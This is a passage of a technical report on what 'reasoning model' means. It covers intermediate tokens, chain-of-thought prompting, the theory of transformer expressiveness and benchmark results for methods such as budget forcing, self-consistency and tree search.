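# What "reasoning model" means: intermediate tokens, prompting or training

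## What a language model does when it writes before it answers

The term "reasoning model" has no agreed definition, but it most commonly means a large language model that works through a problem in writing before it gives a final answer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, brought the term into general use in September 2024 with its o1 model, and two years later most leading models fit almost any definition of it. People who use the term may mean the text that the model writes, a way of prompting the model to write it, or a kind of training that rewards the model for reaching correct answers. These three usually occur together, so the difference seldom matters in ordinary conversation, but it does matter when someone compares "reasoning" with "non-reasoning" models and wants to know why their scores differ.

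### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text such as a word, part of a word or a single digit. Each run of the network over a sequence of tokens, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. This process, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

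The loop generates the working and the answer in the same way. A model that answers a question *x* immediately draws its answer *a* from p(*a* | *x*). A model that first writes some other text *z* draws *a* from p(*a* | *x*, *z*), which can be a very different distribution. The model conditions each new token on everything it has already written, useful or not.

Writing also buys computation. A network has a fixed number of layers, so a network of sixty layers takes sixty steps in sequence per pass, whether the question is easy or hard. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, traced part of the weakness of language models at multi-step arithmetic to this limit: a model that must answer immediately cannot spend more effort on a harder problem. Twenty extra tokens allow twenty more runs of sixty steps, and each run starts from a text that already holds the earlier results.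 (A longer text makes each pass wider, since the network relates tokens to one another, but it does not make the pass any deeper.)

Their example is the sum 29 + 57, with each digit as its own token. If the model answers directly, its first token must be 8, the tens digit. But 8 is correct only because 9 + 7 carries a 1, so the network has to work out the ones column and the carry in a single pass. If the model writes out the steps, it can start with the ones column. It writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with a carry of 0, and then it copies out 86. About two dozen tokens precede the answer, and each requires at most a sum of single digits. When the model reaches the 8, the carry is already in its input. Large models can add two-digit numbers without these steps, but GPT-3, OpenAI's main model at the time, struggled once the numbers had more than three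 digits.

In this report, intermediate tokens are all the tokens a model generates between the question and its final answer. Other writers call them a scratchpad, a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Many current products put them in a thinking block, a marked-off part of the output that users often cannot see. In Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, the sample question is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The thinking block holds three lines of Euclid's algorithm, with remainders of 147, 21 and 0, and the visible reply then gives the answer, 21. Even there, the reader sees only a summary of the intermediate tokens, because Anthropic never returns the raw text. The guide contrasts thinking with answering "in a single pass", but this is a loose use of the phrase, since a direct answer of ten tokens still takes ten forward passes.

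### Base models and chat models

How a model uses its chance to write before answering depends on its training, which comes in stages. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, as weeks or months of computation on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with another question, because questions follow one another in texts such as exam papers.

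All later training is post-training. Developers may have the model imitate good examples or use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a maths problem. The automatically checked kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A chat model is a base model that has been post-trained to follow instructions, but not specially trained to write long intermediate text.

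Bengio and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers that it is a sugar cube, then explains line by line how a sugar cube fits. A reasoning system goes through the clues, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, rules out two of them and answers that it is a coffee bean. Both replies contain several sentences of explanation, but the first system wrote its explanation after the answer, where under autoregressive generation it could no longer change the answer. This single pair of replies was adapted for teaching and doesn't measure how often writing before answering helps.

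### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Researchers were training models to write out their steps in natural language as early as 2017. The 2021 scratchpad paper by Nye and colleagues gave the idea its computational rationale and tested it on tasks where every step has a correct value. They trained models of between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on 100,000 addition problems with numbers of up to eight digits. Some models saw only the problems and answers, while others also saw the steps of long addition (the scratchpad). Above a certain size, the models trained with a scratchpad could solve such problems, and they improved steadily with size on nine- and ten-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training. Models trained on answers alone failed even at the largest size tested.

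The scratchpad models had also seen more information during training, which could explain their better results. To check this, the researchers took a model that had learned to use the scratchpad and trained it further to answer directly. It did no better than a model that had never seen the steps. So the extra information in training does not by itself account for the gain, and much of the gain seems to come from writing out the steps when answering.

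Writing steps did not always help. The researchers also asked a model of 137 billion parameters to predict the output of short Python programs written by people, with and without a scratchpad in which it recorded each line executed and the value of each variable. After training on only 374 programming tasks, the model got about 5% of test tasks right with the scratchpad and 10% without it. Its record of the execution was fully correct on fewer than 1% of tasks, so it mostly based its answers on incorrect records. The researchers then added 17,000 programs to the training data, which the model had generated and an ordinary Python interpreter had run. After this training, the model got 17% of test tasks right with the scratchpad and 5% without it.

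Two remarks in the paper anticipate later work. The same large model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials rose from 8.8% to 20.1%, with no training on the task, just because its prompt contained four examples with the steps written out. One next step the researchers proposed was reinforcement learning, in which the model would be rewarded for correct answers, receive less reward the more scratchpad tokens it used, and learn for itself what to write.

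Prompting came first. In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Wei and colleagues, presented worked examples in the prompt as a simple general method. In May of that year, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* introduced a simpler method, an instruction to think step by step. Some later writers distinguish scratchpads from chains of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, treats a scratchpad as a workspace whose contents later steps reuse, and a chain of thought as only a sequence of steps. The way models generate text gives this distinction little support, since in both cases every later pass takes all the earlier text as input. The two do differ in how the model came to write the steps.

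OpenAI released o1 in preview on 12 September 2024 and called the new series "reasoning models" in its launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview*. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which OpenAI published the same day, attributed the model's ability to reinforcement learning on its chain of thought. On the 2024 papers of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while the chat model GPT-4o solved 12%. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), the developer Simon Willison instead suggested that one could see o1 as a specialised extension of the step-by-step prompt. He disliked the word "reasoning" because he thought it had no robust definition for language models.

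Researchers adopted the category before the month was out. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tests o1 as a new kind of model, a "Large Reasoning Model". *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), which followed in October, makes the same division and cites OpenAI's launch post for it, while describing o1's architecture and operation as unknown. The term therefore entered the research literature from a product announcement, before anyone outside the company could inspect what it referred to.

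That changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 with an account of its training. R1 became the best-known example of the approach, but Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that a report on a similar model, Kimi k1.5, came out the same day, and that the term RLVR was already two months old. In 2026 he wrote that most current language models are effectively reasoning models. In several of the newest ones, users can no longer turn off the intermediate tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none", and Anthropic does not allow thinking to be off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. Google Cloud has the same rule for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

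### Three views and six cases

People explain the term "reasoning model" in three ways. On the token view, a reasoning model is one that generates intermediate tokens, usually many, before its answer. On the prompting view, reasoning is a way of using a language model, and any sufficiently capable model can do it with the right prompt. On the training view, a reasoning model is one whose post-training rewarded correct final answers, usually in a set format, so that it learned to write whatever intermediate text leads to them.

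Writers switch between these meanings without saying so. Raschka defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate trace, but a few paragraphs later explains that today's models count because developers trained them much as DeepSeek trained R1. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) represents reasoning as a function that takes a prompt and a context and returns a text *T* and an answer *A*. It then names chain-of-thought prompting and the training of large reasoning models as the two main ways to do this. Classifying actual models also takes care. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, divides 42 models into those that emit reasoning tokens by default, those that emit them only with a reasoning setting turned on, and those that have no such mode. For four of the models,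 neither the documentation nor the published metadata showed which group they belonged to, so the author had to run them to find out.

The views lead to the same conclusion about o1 in everyday use, so we can't use ordinary examples to choose between them. The following cases separate the features that o1 combines.

- A chat model told to think step by step. Its weights stay as they were, and the steps appear in the visible reply. Nobody trained it specially to produce long working, yet the working precedes the answer and can influence it.

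- A reward-trained model at its normal setting, such as o1 or R1. OpenAI tells developers to expect anything from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

- The same weights with an empty thinking block. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a switch for this. As Raschka explains, turning thinking off places a thinking block with nothing in it at the start of the reply, and the model carries on from there straight to its answer. The switch works because Qwen3's training included examples with empty blocks. Not one weight changes between the two settings.

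- A chat model that has only imitated another model's traces. This is distillation: a "student" model learns to reproduce the intermediate tokens and answers of a "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models from as few as 1,000 such examples. The student writes long working before it answers, but no reward for correct answers ever shaped its own weights, although one may have shaped the teacher's.

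- A base model sampled and searched by an outside program. The program might collect many answers to one question and return the most common, or explore partial solutions and discard those that fail a check. Brown, in *RL for LLMs*, a set of lecture slides by an OpenAI researcher, cites Google's mathematical model Minerva, which went from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark of competition problems through majority voting alone. The gain levelled off before 100 samples. Here the total number of tokens can be very large while each single attempt stays short, and the comparison between attempts takes place outside the model.

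- A model that repeats internal computation without writing anything. Researchers were building networks of this sort well before the scratchpad. Some apply the same layer again and again, and decide from the input how often to do so before they produce an output. Nye and colleagues offered the scratchpad as a simpler route to the same flexibility, one that left the architecture alone. Such a network can spend more steps on a harder problem, as o1 does, but it leaves no intermediate tokens to count or read.

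## The view that a reasoning model is one that spends many tokens before answering

A practical advantage of the token view is that anyone who can see a model's output, or just its token count, can apply the definition without knowing how the developer trained the model.

Raschka, who requires only that the model output an intermediate trace, cautions that readers shouldn't expect a reasoning model to reason like a person, just as an artificial neural network doesn't literally work like a brain. Pingzhi Li (2025), in *Debating If LLM Reasoning Is "Actually Reasoning" Is Meaningless*, argues that the dispute over whether language models truly reason is empty until someone defines reasoning. He understands reasoning models simply as models that generate more intermediate tokens before a final answer, and "Nothing more is promised." OpenAI uses the same criterion in its current developer documentation: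 "Reasoning models use internal reasoning tokens before producing a response." It counts these tokens separately from the visible output, bills them as output, and advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting.

These definitions disagree about some cases. Li counts sampling many answers and keeping the best one as a way to spend more tokens, so a base model with an outside search program may qualify as a reasoning model. Raschka treats such sampling as a separate technique that works with any model. OpenAI counts only the tokens in its own hidden category, but Raschka calls the tags that mark off a thinking block "cosmetic", because a developer could train the same model without them and probably get similar scores. If he is right, it doesn't matter whether the working appears in a hidden block or in the visible reply, and a chat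 model told to think step by step is a reasoning model for as long as it does so.

### Why some problems need written steps

Theoretical work supports the token view. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and theorists have studied which problems a transformer can solve only if it generates intermediate tokens before its answer.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and each of *n* instructions rearranges them. To find their final order, a person would write down the order after every instruction. A transformer can do the same, using a different token for each of the 120 possible orders. Each forward pass then only has to find the latest order and the next instruction and combine them, and the last of the *n* tokens gives the answer.

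A transformer that answers immediately must process all *n* instructions within its fixed number of layers. It could merge neighbouring instructions in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. This takes about log₂ *n* rounds, which is 10 for a thousand instructions and 20 for a million, so any fixed number of layers is too few for a long enough list. Most theorists believe that no method avoids this growth. Some long problems don't need more layers as they grow. To add *n* numbers modulo 2, for example, a network can count the odd ones all at once.

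To make this exact, theorists compare transformers with circuits of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length. Each gate may be AND, OR, NOT or a majority vote, over any number of inputs. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) reports that essentially all known results put transformers without intermediate tokens inside TC⁰. The cups problem is probably outside TC⁰.

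Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains if it may write *t* intermediate tokens on an input of length *n*. The gain depends on how fast *t* grows with *n*:

- With about log *n* tokens, the transformer gains little. It still can't solve any problem that needs more than logarithmic memory, and Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem on which so few tokens would help.
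- With about *n* tokens, it can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The cups are a machine with 120 states.
- With about *n*² tokens, it can decide whether a path leads from one point to another through a network of one-way links.
- With a number of tokens polynomial in *n*, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

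These results follow largely from a pair of bounds. Write TIME(*t*) for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t* steps, and CoT(*t*) for those that a transformer can solve with *t* intermediate tokens. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

TIME(*t*) ⊆ CoT(*t*) ⊆ TIME(*t*² + *n*²).

To prove the left half, Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records one step of the machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer has no tape to read, so it adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and retrieves the symbol written then. The intermediate tokens therefore provide memory as well as time. The right half holds because each pass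 compares the newest token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the sequence's length.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved a similar result for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits. With *T* intermediate tokens, such a transformer can compute anything that a circuit of *T* gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, with and without written steps. Without steps, the models could learn modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel. The other three tasks, including a version of the cups problem, probably require serial work. On these, models without steps needed very many layers or failed, while models with steps needed only a few layers to succeed.

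The theorems rest on several assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates tokens to one another, and a slightly modified form of normalisation. The precision of the numbers in their model also grows slowly with the length of the text. In their setting, the claim that written steps add power depends on unproved conjectures, since, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, nobody has shown that TC⁰ is smaller than P. Li and colleagues need no such conjecture only because they fix the precision, but a transformer with fixed precision can't spread its attention evenly over a long enough input. The limits also concern perfect answers on inputs of every length. A network of sixty layers has enough depth, in principle, to merge a very long list of cup instructions in pairs, so the theorems alone don't explain why a real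 model fails on a list of thirty.

The positive results prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal note this caveat and add that it does not apply to the negative results, because if no weights can solve a problem without written steps, no training can produce a model that does. The theory thus gives a good reason to treat intermediate tokens as a resource, like time or memory. It does not set a number of tokens that counts as "many", since the number needed grows with the problem, with about twenty tokens needed for twenty cup instructions.

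### What the tokens cost

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of generating a token at 2 operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and the rule counts only these active parameters. A model with 30 billion active parameters therefore spends about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. If it writes 200 intermediate tokens, it spends 1.2 × 10¹³ operations on them, and if it writes 20,000, it spends 1.2 × 10¹⁵. (The rule leaves out part of the cost of attention, which grows with the length of the text, so the true ratio is somewhat more than a hundred.)

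A developer could instead use the same 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations to generate 200 tokens with a model that has 3 trillion active parameters, or to have the original model write a hundred separate 200-token replies, from which a program takes the most common answer. Neither option allows nearly as many steps in sequence. In a network of sixty layers, 200 tokens allow 12,000 layers of computation in sequence, while 20,000 tokens allow 1.2 million. When a model that writes 20,000 tokens outscores one of the same size that writes 200, it has had both a hundred times the computation and a chain of steps a hundred times as long.

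### One model at several budgets

Researchers can find out what the tokens themselves contribute by changing their number without changing the weights. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *s1* with a model they had trained themselves. They collected 59,029 questions, had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace and an answer for each, and selected 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and diversity. Only about 54% of the selected examples had correct answers. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a chat model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate them, which took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

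Budget forcing is a method for controlling the length of a model's reasoning traces. To end the reasoning, a program inserts the marker that closes the thinking block, and the model goes on to its answer. To extend it, the program blocks that marker when the model would generate it and adds the word "Wait" instead. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait" was added, it went through the letters again and found three.

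The accuracy of s1, in percent, changed as follows with the number of times the program added "Wait":

| "Wait" added | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 50.0 | 26.7 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| Once | 53.3 | 30.0 | 92.8 | 59.6 |
| Twice | 53.3 | 33.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Four times | 56.7 | 36.7 | 92.2 | 58.6 |

MATH500 has 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7%, the paper's main example of the method, means the model solved two more problems. Muennighoff and colleagues also warn that scores can change significantly between runs with identical settings. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A week later they released s1.1, trained on traces from DeepSeek's R1 for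 the same questions. Adding "Wait" once or twice did not improve its AIME scores, though its GPQA score rose from 60.6% to 63.6%.

The inserted word also affected the score. In a separate comparison, blocking the end marker twice without adding text lowered the GPQA score from 57.6% to 55.1%, while blocking it twice and adding "Wait" raised it to 59.6%.

The researchers tested shorter budgets on a version of the model trained to expect a token limit in the prompt. In some runs they only stated the limit, and the model largely ignored it. In others they also enforced it. The results on AIME 2024 were:

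| Stated limit | Average tokens, not enforced | Accuracy | Average tokens, enforced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

Muennighoff and colleagues see a clear scaling trend in the runs where the token limit was enforced. Comparison with the unenforced runs supports this only at the lowest limit, 1,024 tokens, where enforcement reduced the number of solved problems from eight to one. From 2,048 tokens upwards, enforcement made no difference to accuracy. Accuracy also rose from 26.7% to 40.0% in the unenforced runs, where the number of tokens hardly changed, so something other than length must have caused that rise, perhaps the wording of the prompt or chance. Even the drop at 1,024 tokens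 is hard to interpret, because a model interrupted partway through may do worse than one that set out to be brief.

All of these runs used a model that had already learned to write long traces. The Qwen chat model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024 before this training and 50.0% after it, without budget forcing. That is a gain of seven problems, compared with two from adding "Wait" four times. The experiment is therefore evidence that tokens matter to a model that has learned to use them, at least up to a point, but it doesn't show that the same number of tokens would help the original chat model as much. The researchers also sampled up to 64 answers per question from the chat model and took a majority vote, which still scored below s1. But s1 had extra training and also wrote one long trace instead of many short ones, so this comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

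### Length, difficulty and accuracy

If the number of tokens measured how much work a problem takes, harder problems would produce longer traces. OpenAI says its models use fewer tokens for simpler tasks, and Muennighoff and colleagues made the same assumption when they used trace length as a sign of difficulty in choosing their 1,000 examples.

Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, tested the assumption on mazes, where they could measure difficulty exactly by counting the steps needed by A*, a standard method of finding the shortest path. They trained a transformer of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, all on a 30-by-30 grid and made by one algorithm, to write out a trace of the A* steps followed by the path. On new mazes of the same type, the model found a correct path 80% of the time, and the length of its traces roughly followed the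 difficulty. On mazes from other algorithms, trace length followed difficulty only loosely, and on one type not at all. On 100 grids with no walls, the model found a valid path only 5 times, and on some it kept writing until it reached the limit of 32,000 tokens.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how close a problem is to the training data rather than how much computation it needs. They tested a small model trained only to imitate search steps, with no reward for correct answers. It mostly failed on the grids without walls, so its long traces there may just be a symptom of failure. Large reasoning models may adapt their trace length to the problem better. Still, a long trace alone doesn't show that a problem was hard.

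Not every token in a long trace contributes to the answer. In *EAT*, Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) interrupted reasoning models after each line of their traces and sampled 128 answers each time. Accuracy often levelled off early, sometimes within the first 10–20% of the token budget, while the model went on checking and rewriting. To save these tokens, the researchers regularly inserted the end-of-reasoning marker, measured the model's uncertainty about the next token, and ended the trace once that uncertainty stopped changing. This method used 12–22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME with no loss of accuracy.

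Longer traces can also go with worse results. When Muennighoff and colleagues sampled from s1 until they got traces under a given limit, accuracy fell as they raised the limit from 3,500 to 16,000 tokens. They suspect that short traces tend to be those where the model was on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking, which would mean that the errors lengthen the traces rather than the reverse.

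In another comparison, they trained one version of the model on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the endings of 74% of them. This version wrote an average of 20,721 tokens per AIME problem and solved 30% of the problems. A version trained on complete examples wrote an average of 6,984 tokens and solved 50%. A definition based only on token count would make the first version the stronger example of a reasoning model, even though it had mainly failed to learn how to finish.

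Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that models that write out their steps can do worse than models that answer directly. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements of propositional logic were true or false, training some to write a proof before the verdict and others to give only the verdict. They trained both kinds on statements with short proofs and tested them on statements with longer ones. The models that wrote proofs usually did better on varied statements with relatively short proofs. But on one family of statements with very long proofs, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly beat its proof-writing counterpart by as much as 50 percentage points.

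This is the opposite of what the theory might suggest, since written steps should help most on problems with many steps. The models that wrote proofs gave fewer wrong verdicts, but they often failed to finish long proofs and so never reached a verdict. The theorems assume that a transformer can write for as long as it needs without making a mistake, which these models could not do. However, they had learned from fixed proofs, and a model that learns from rewards to write its own working might avoid the problem.

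Whether a larger token budget helps also depends on the type of question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5 and distilled versions of R1, each at several budgets. Larger budgets did not effectively improve answers to questions that depend on factual knowledge. This fits the theory well enough, since extra steps add computation but a model can't compute a date it never learned.

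Finally, it is unclear how many tokens are enough. Wang and colleagues write that step-by-step prompting often produces a few hundred tokens and that trained reasoning models often produce more than 5,000. But these ranges overlap, because OpenAI's models may use only a few hundred tokens on an easy problem. With a threshold of 1,000 tokens, the same model could be a reasoning model on one question and not on the next. Raschka's definition avoids this problem by requiring only a trace, but it doesn't separate o1 from a chat model with a good prompt.

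### Useful computation instead of length

Defenders of the token view can reply that a reasoning model is one that can use a variable amount of computation on a question and gives better answers when it uses more. Length is only a rough measure of this ability. Li's one-line summary of reasoning in language models likewise combines more tokens with better performance. This definition doesn't count redundant tokens and needs no threshold for how many tokens are enough. Researchers can apply it by giving the same model different computation budgets and checking whether its accuracy rises with the budget.

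This definition is better and closer to the theory, in which tokens matter because they add serial steps and memory, but it is no longer really about tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats written steps and hidden computation as two ways to increase the number of sequential steps. It cites a proof that looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly, can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. If the criterion is useful variable computation, a looped model that writes nothing before its answer can also be a reasoning model.

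The revised definition also makes the label depend on the task. A model could be a reasoning model for competition mathematics but not for history questions. And since the definition applies regardless of why a model benefits from extra tokens, it includes models that nobody trained to write long traces. The largest model in the 2021 scratchpad paper would qualify for evaluating polynomials, since it improved at that task with only worked examples in its prompt.

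## The view that reasoning is a way of prompting open to any model

The prompting view starts from cases like the scratchpad model's improvement with polynomials. If a model fails a problem under one instruction and solves it under another, the difference can't come from the weights, which are the same both times. On this view, a "reasoning model" is just a model whose developer has made step-by-step working the default. Willison's suggestion that o1 extends the step-by-step prompt is close to this view.

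### Worked examples and a single sentence

The best-known evidence is from 2022, when most models answered a question immediately unless the prompt led them to do otherwise. For *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight maths problems with step-by-step solutions and put them in the prompt before each new question. Prompts at the time usually gave examples with only their answers. In the paper's illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied that 27 apples were left when the prompt's example gave only an answer. When the same example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

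On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, adding steps to the eight examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9%. It raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, from 19.7% to 63.1%. Neither model was trained further. The previous best score, 55%, came from fine-tuning GPT-3 on about 7,500 problems and training a second model of the same size to judge its solutions.

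Wei and colleagues also tested whether the steps had to come before the answer. When the examples gave the answer and then the steps, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, as one would expect if the model has to write the steps before it can use them.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then removed the examples. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. Once it had written its working, they added a second phrase, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the number that followed. The table compares accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for PaLM and for a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions:

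| Prompt | GPT-3 | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4 | 12.5 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6 | 17.9 |
| Eight examples with steps | 48.7 | 56.9 |

One sentence therefore gave most of the improvement from the worked examples, although it contained nothing about how to solve a word problem. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7%. The effect depended on the wording, since "Let's think" alone reached 57.5%, while "Don't think. Just feel." and "Abrakadabra!" left accuracy near 17.7%.

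The gains depended on the subject. GPT-3's accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when it wrote out steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025) later combined results from over 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, and found that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the prompting made almost no difference unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign.

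Some of the apparent gains also came from how researchers obtained the direct answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Kojima and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% when the model wrote out steps. But when they changed the phrase that prompted the final answer, the model scored 54.3% without steps and 52.3% with them. The same change hardly affected the gain on MultiArith.

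An anecdote in the appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper fits the prompting view well. They wanted a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed to write worked examples that would get it to do so, but a third wrote a set that let the model do the task perfectly. If they had stopped after the second attempt, they would have concluded that the model could not do it. They therefore treat a model's score under an ordinary prompt as only a lower bound on what it can do.

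### Votes, searches and checkers

A developer can change more than the wording of the prompt. A program can call the same model many times and combine the results, again without touching the weights. The simplest such method is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The program samples *m* step-by-step solutions to one question, ignores the steps and returns the most common final answer:

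answer = arg max over *a* of the number of samples *i* for which *aᵢ* = *a*.

Suppose ten samples for the cafeteria question end in 9, 27, 9, 3, 29, 9, 27, 43, 26 and 17. Only three of the ten are right, but no other answer occurs more than twice, so the vote returns 9. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says more generally that the correct answer can still win the vote when a model is right only 30% of the time, if its wrong answers are scattered. If its wrong answers are mostly the same, more samples make that wrong answer more certain to win.

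With 40 samples per question, PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method uses about forty times as many tokens and works only where answers can be compared exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice letters can.

Taking a vote can't help when most samples go wrong early. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *Tree of Thoughts* using the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote out such steps in one go, about 60% of its attempts could no longer reach 24 after the first operation.

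Yao and colleagues therefore had a program run a search:

1. It prompts GPT-4 to propose several possible next operations and list the numbers that would remain.
2. It prompts GPT-4 to rate each resulting position as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times over.
3. It keeps the five best positions and repeats the process until three operations have used up all the numbers.

On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 7.3% when it answered directly and 4.0% when an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt had it write out steps. A vote over 100 step-by-step samples solved 9%. The search solved 74%, or 45% when the program kept only one position at each stage. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search visited about 70 positions per puzzle and called the model four times for each, or roughly 280 calls per puzzle. Researchers still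 build on the method, for example in *Framework of Thoughts* (2026).

In that search GPT-4 judged its own partial solutions, whereas in a generate-and-check loop something outside the model does the judging. Yao and colleagues also tried such a loop. Whenever GPT-4 produced a wrong equation, the program had it reflect on its mistakes and try again, up to ten times. This solved 27% of the puzzles, compared with 7.3% for a single direct answer. The loop suits the Game of 24 because, unlike with most everyday questions, a program can check an answer without knowing any solution in advance. It only has to confirm that the equation uses the right numbers and equals 24.

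Outside help can also be limited to arithmetic. Wei and colleagues had a program recalculate the equations in PaLM's written steps, which raised its GSM8K accuracy from 56.9% to 58.6%. Most of the remaining errors were therefore not arithmetic mistakes.

These results support the claim that performance depends on how someone uses a model, but they make it less clear what does the reasoning. In the Game of 24, people decided that a solution should have three steps, chose which ratings GPT-4 could give and wrote the search program, while GPT-4 proposed steps and made the judgements. If the combination counts as reasoning, then "reasoning" describes a system that includes more than the model, and someone who downloads only the weights does not have that system.

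### Step-by-step answers without the prompt

Perhaps the most interesting test of the prompting view used no step-by-step prompt. Programs often generate text by greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every position. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave base models a plain question and a cue for an answer, started a response with each of the ten most likely first tokens, and continued each one by greedy decoding.

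In one of their questions, glasses cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. Sixteen glasses therefore cost 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = 64 dollars. PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, answered "$60.00" under greedy decoding, and several of the alternative openings also led to 60. But the tenth most likely opening was "We", and the reply that began with it worked through the discount and reached 64.

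The program still needs to recognise the good reply without knowing the answer. A majority vote would choose 60 here. Wang and Zhou instead measured how decisively the model produced the tokens of its final answer. For each of those tokens, they subtracted the probability of the second likeliest candidate from that of the likeliest, and then took the average:

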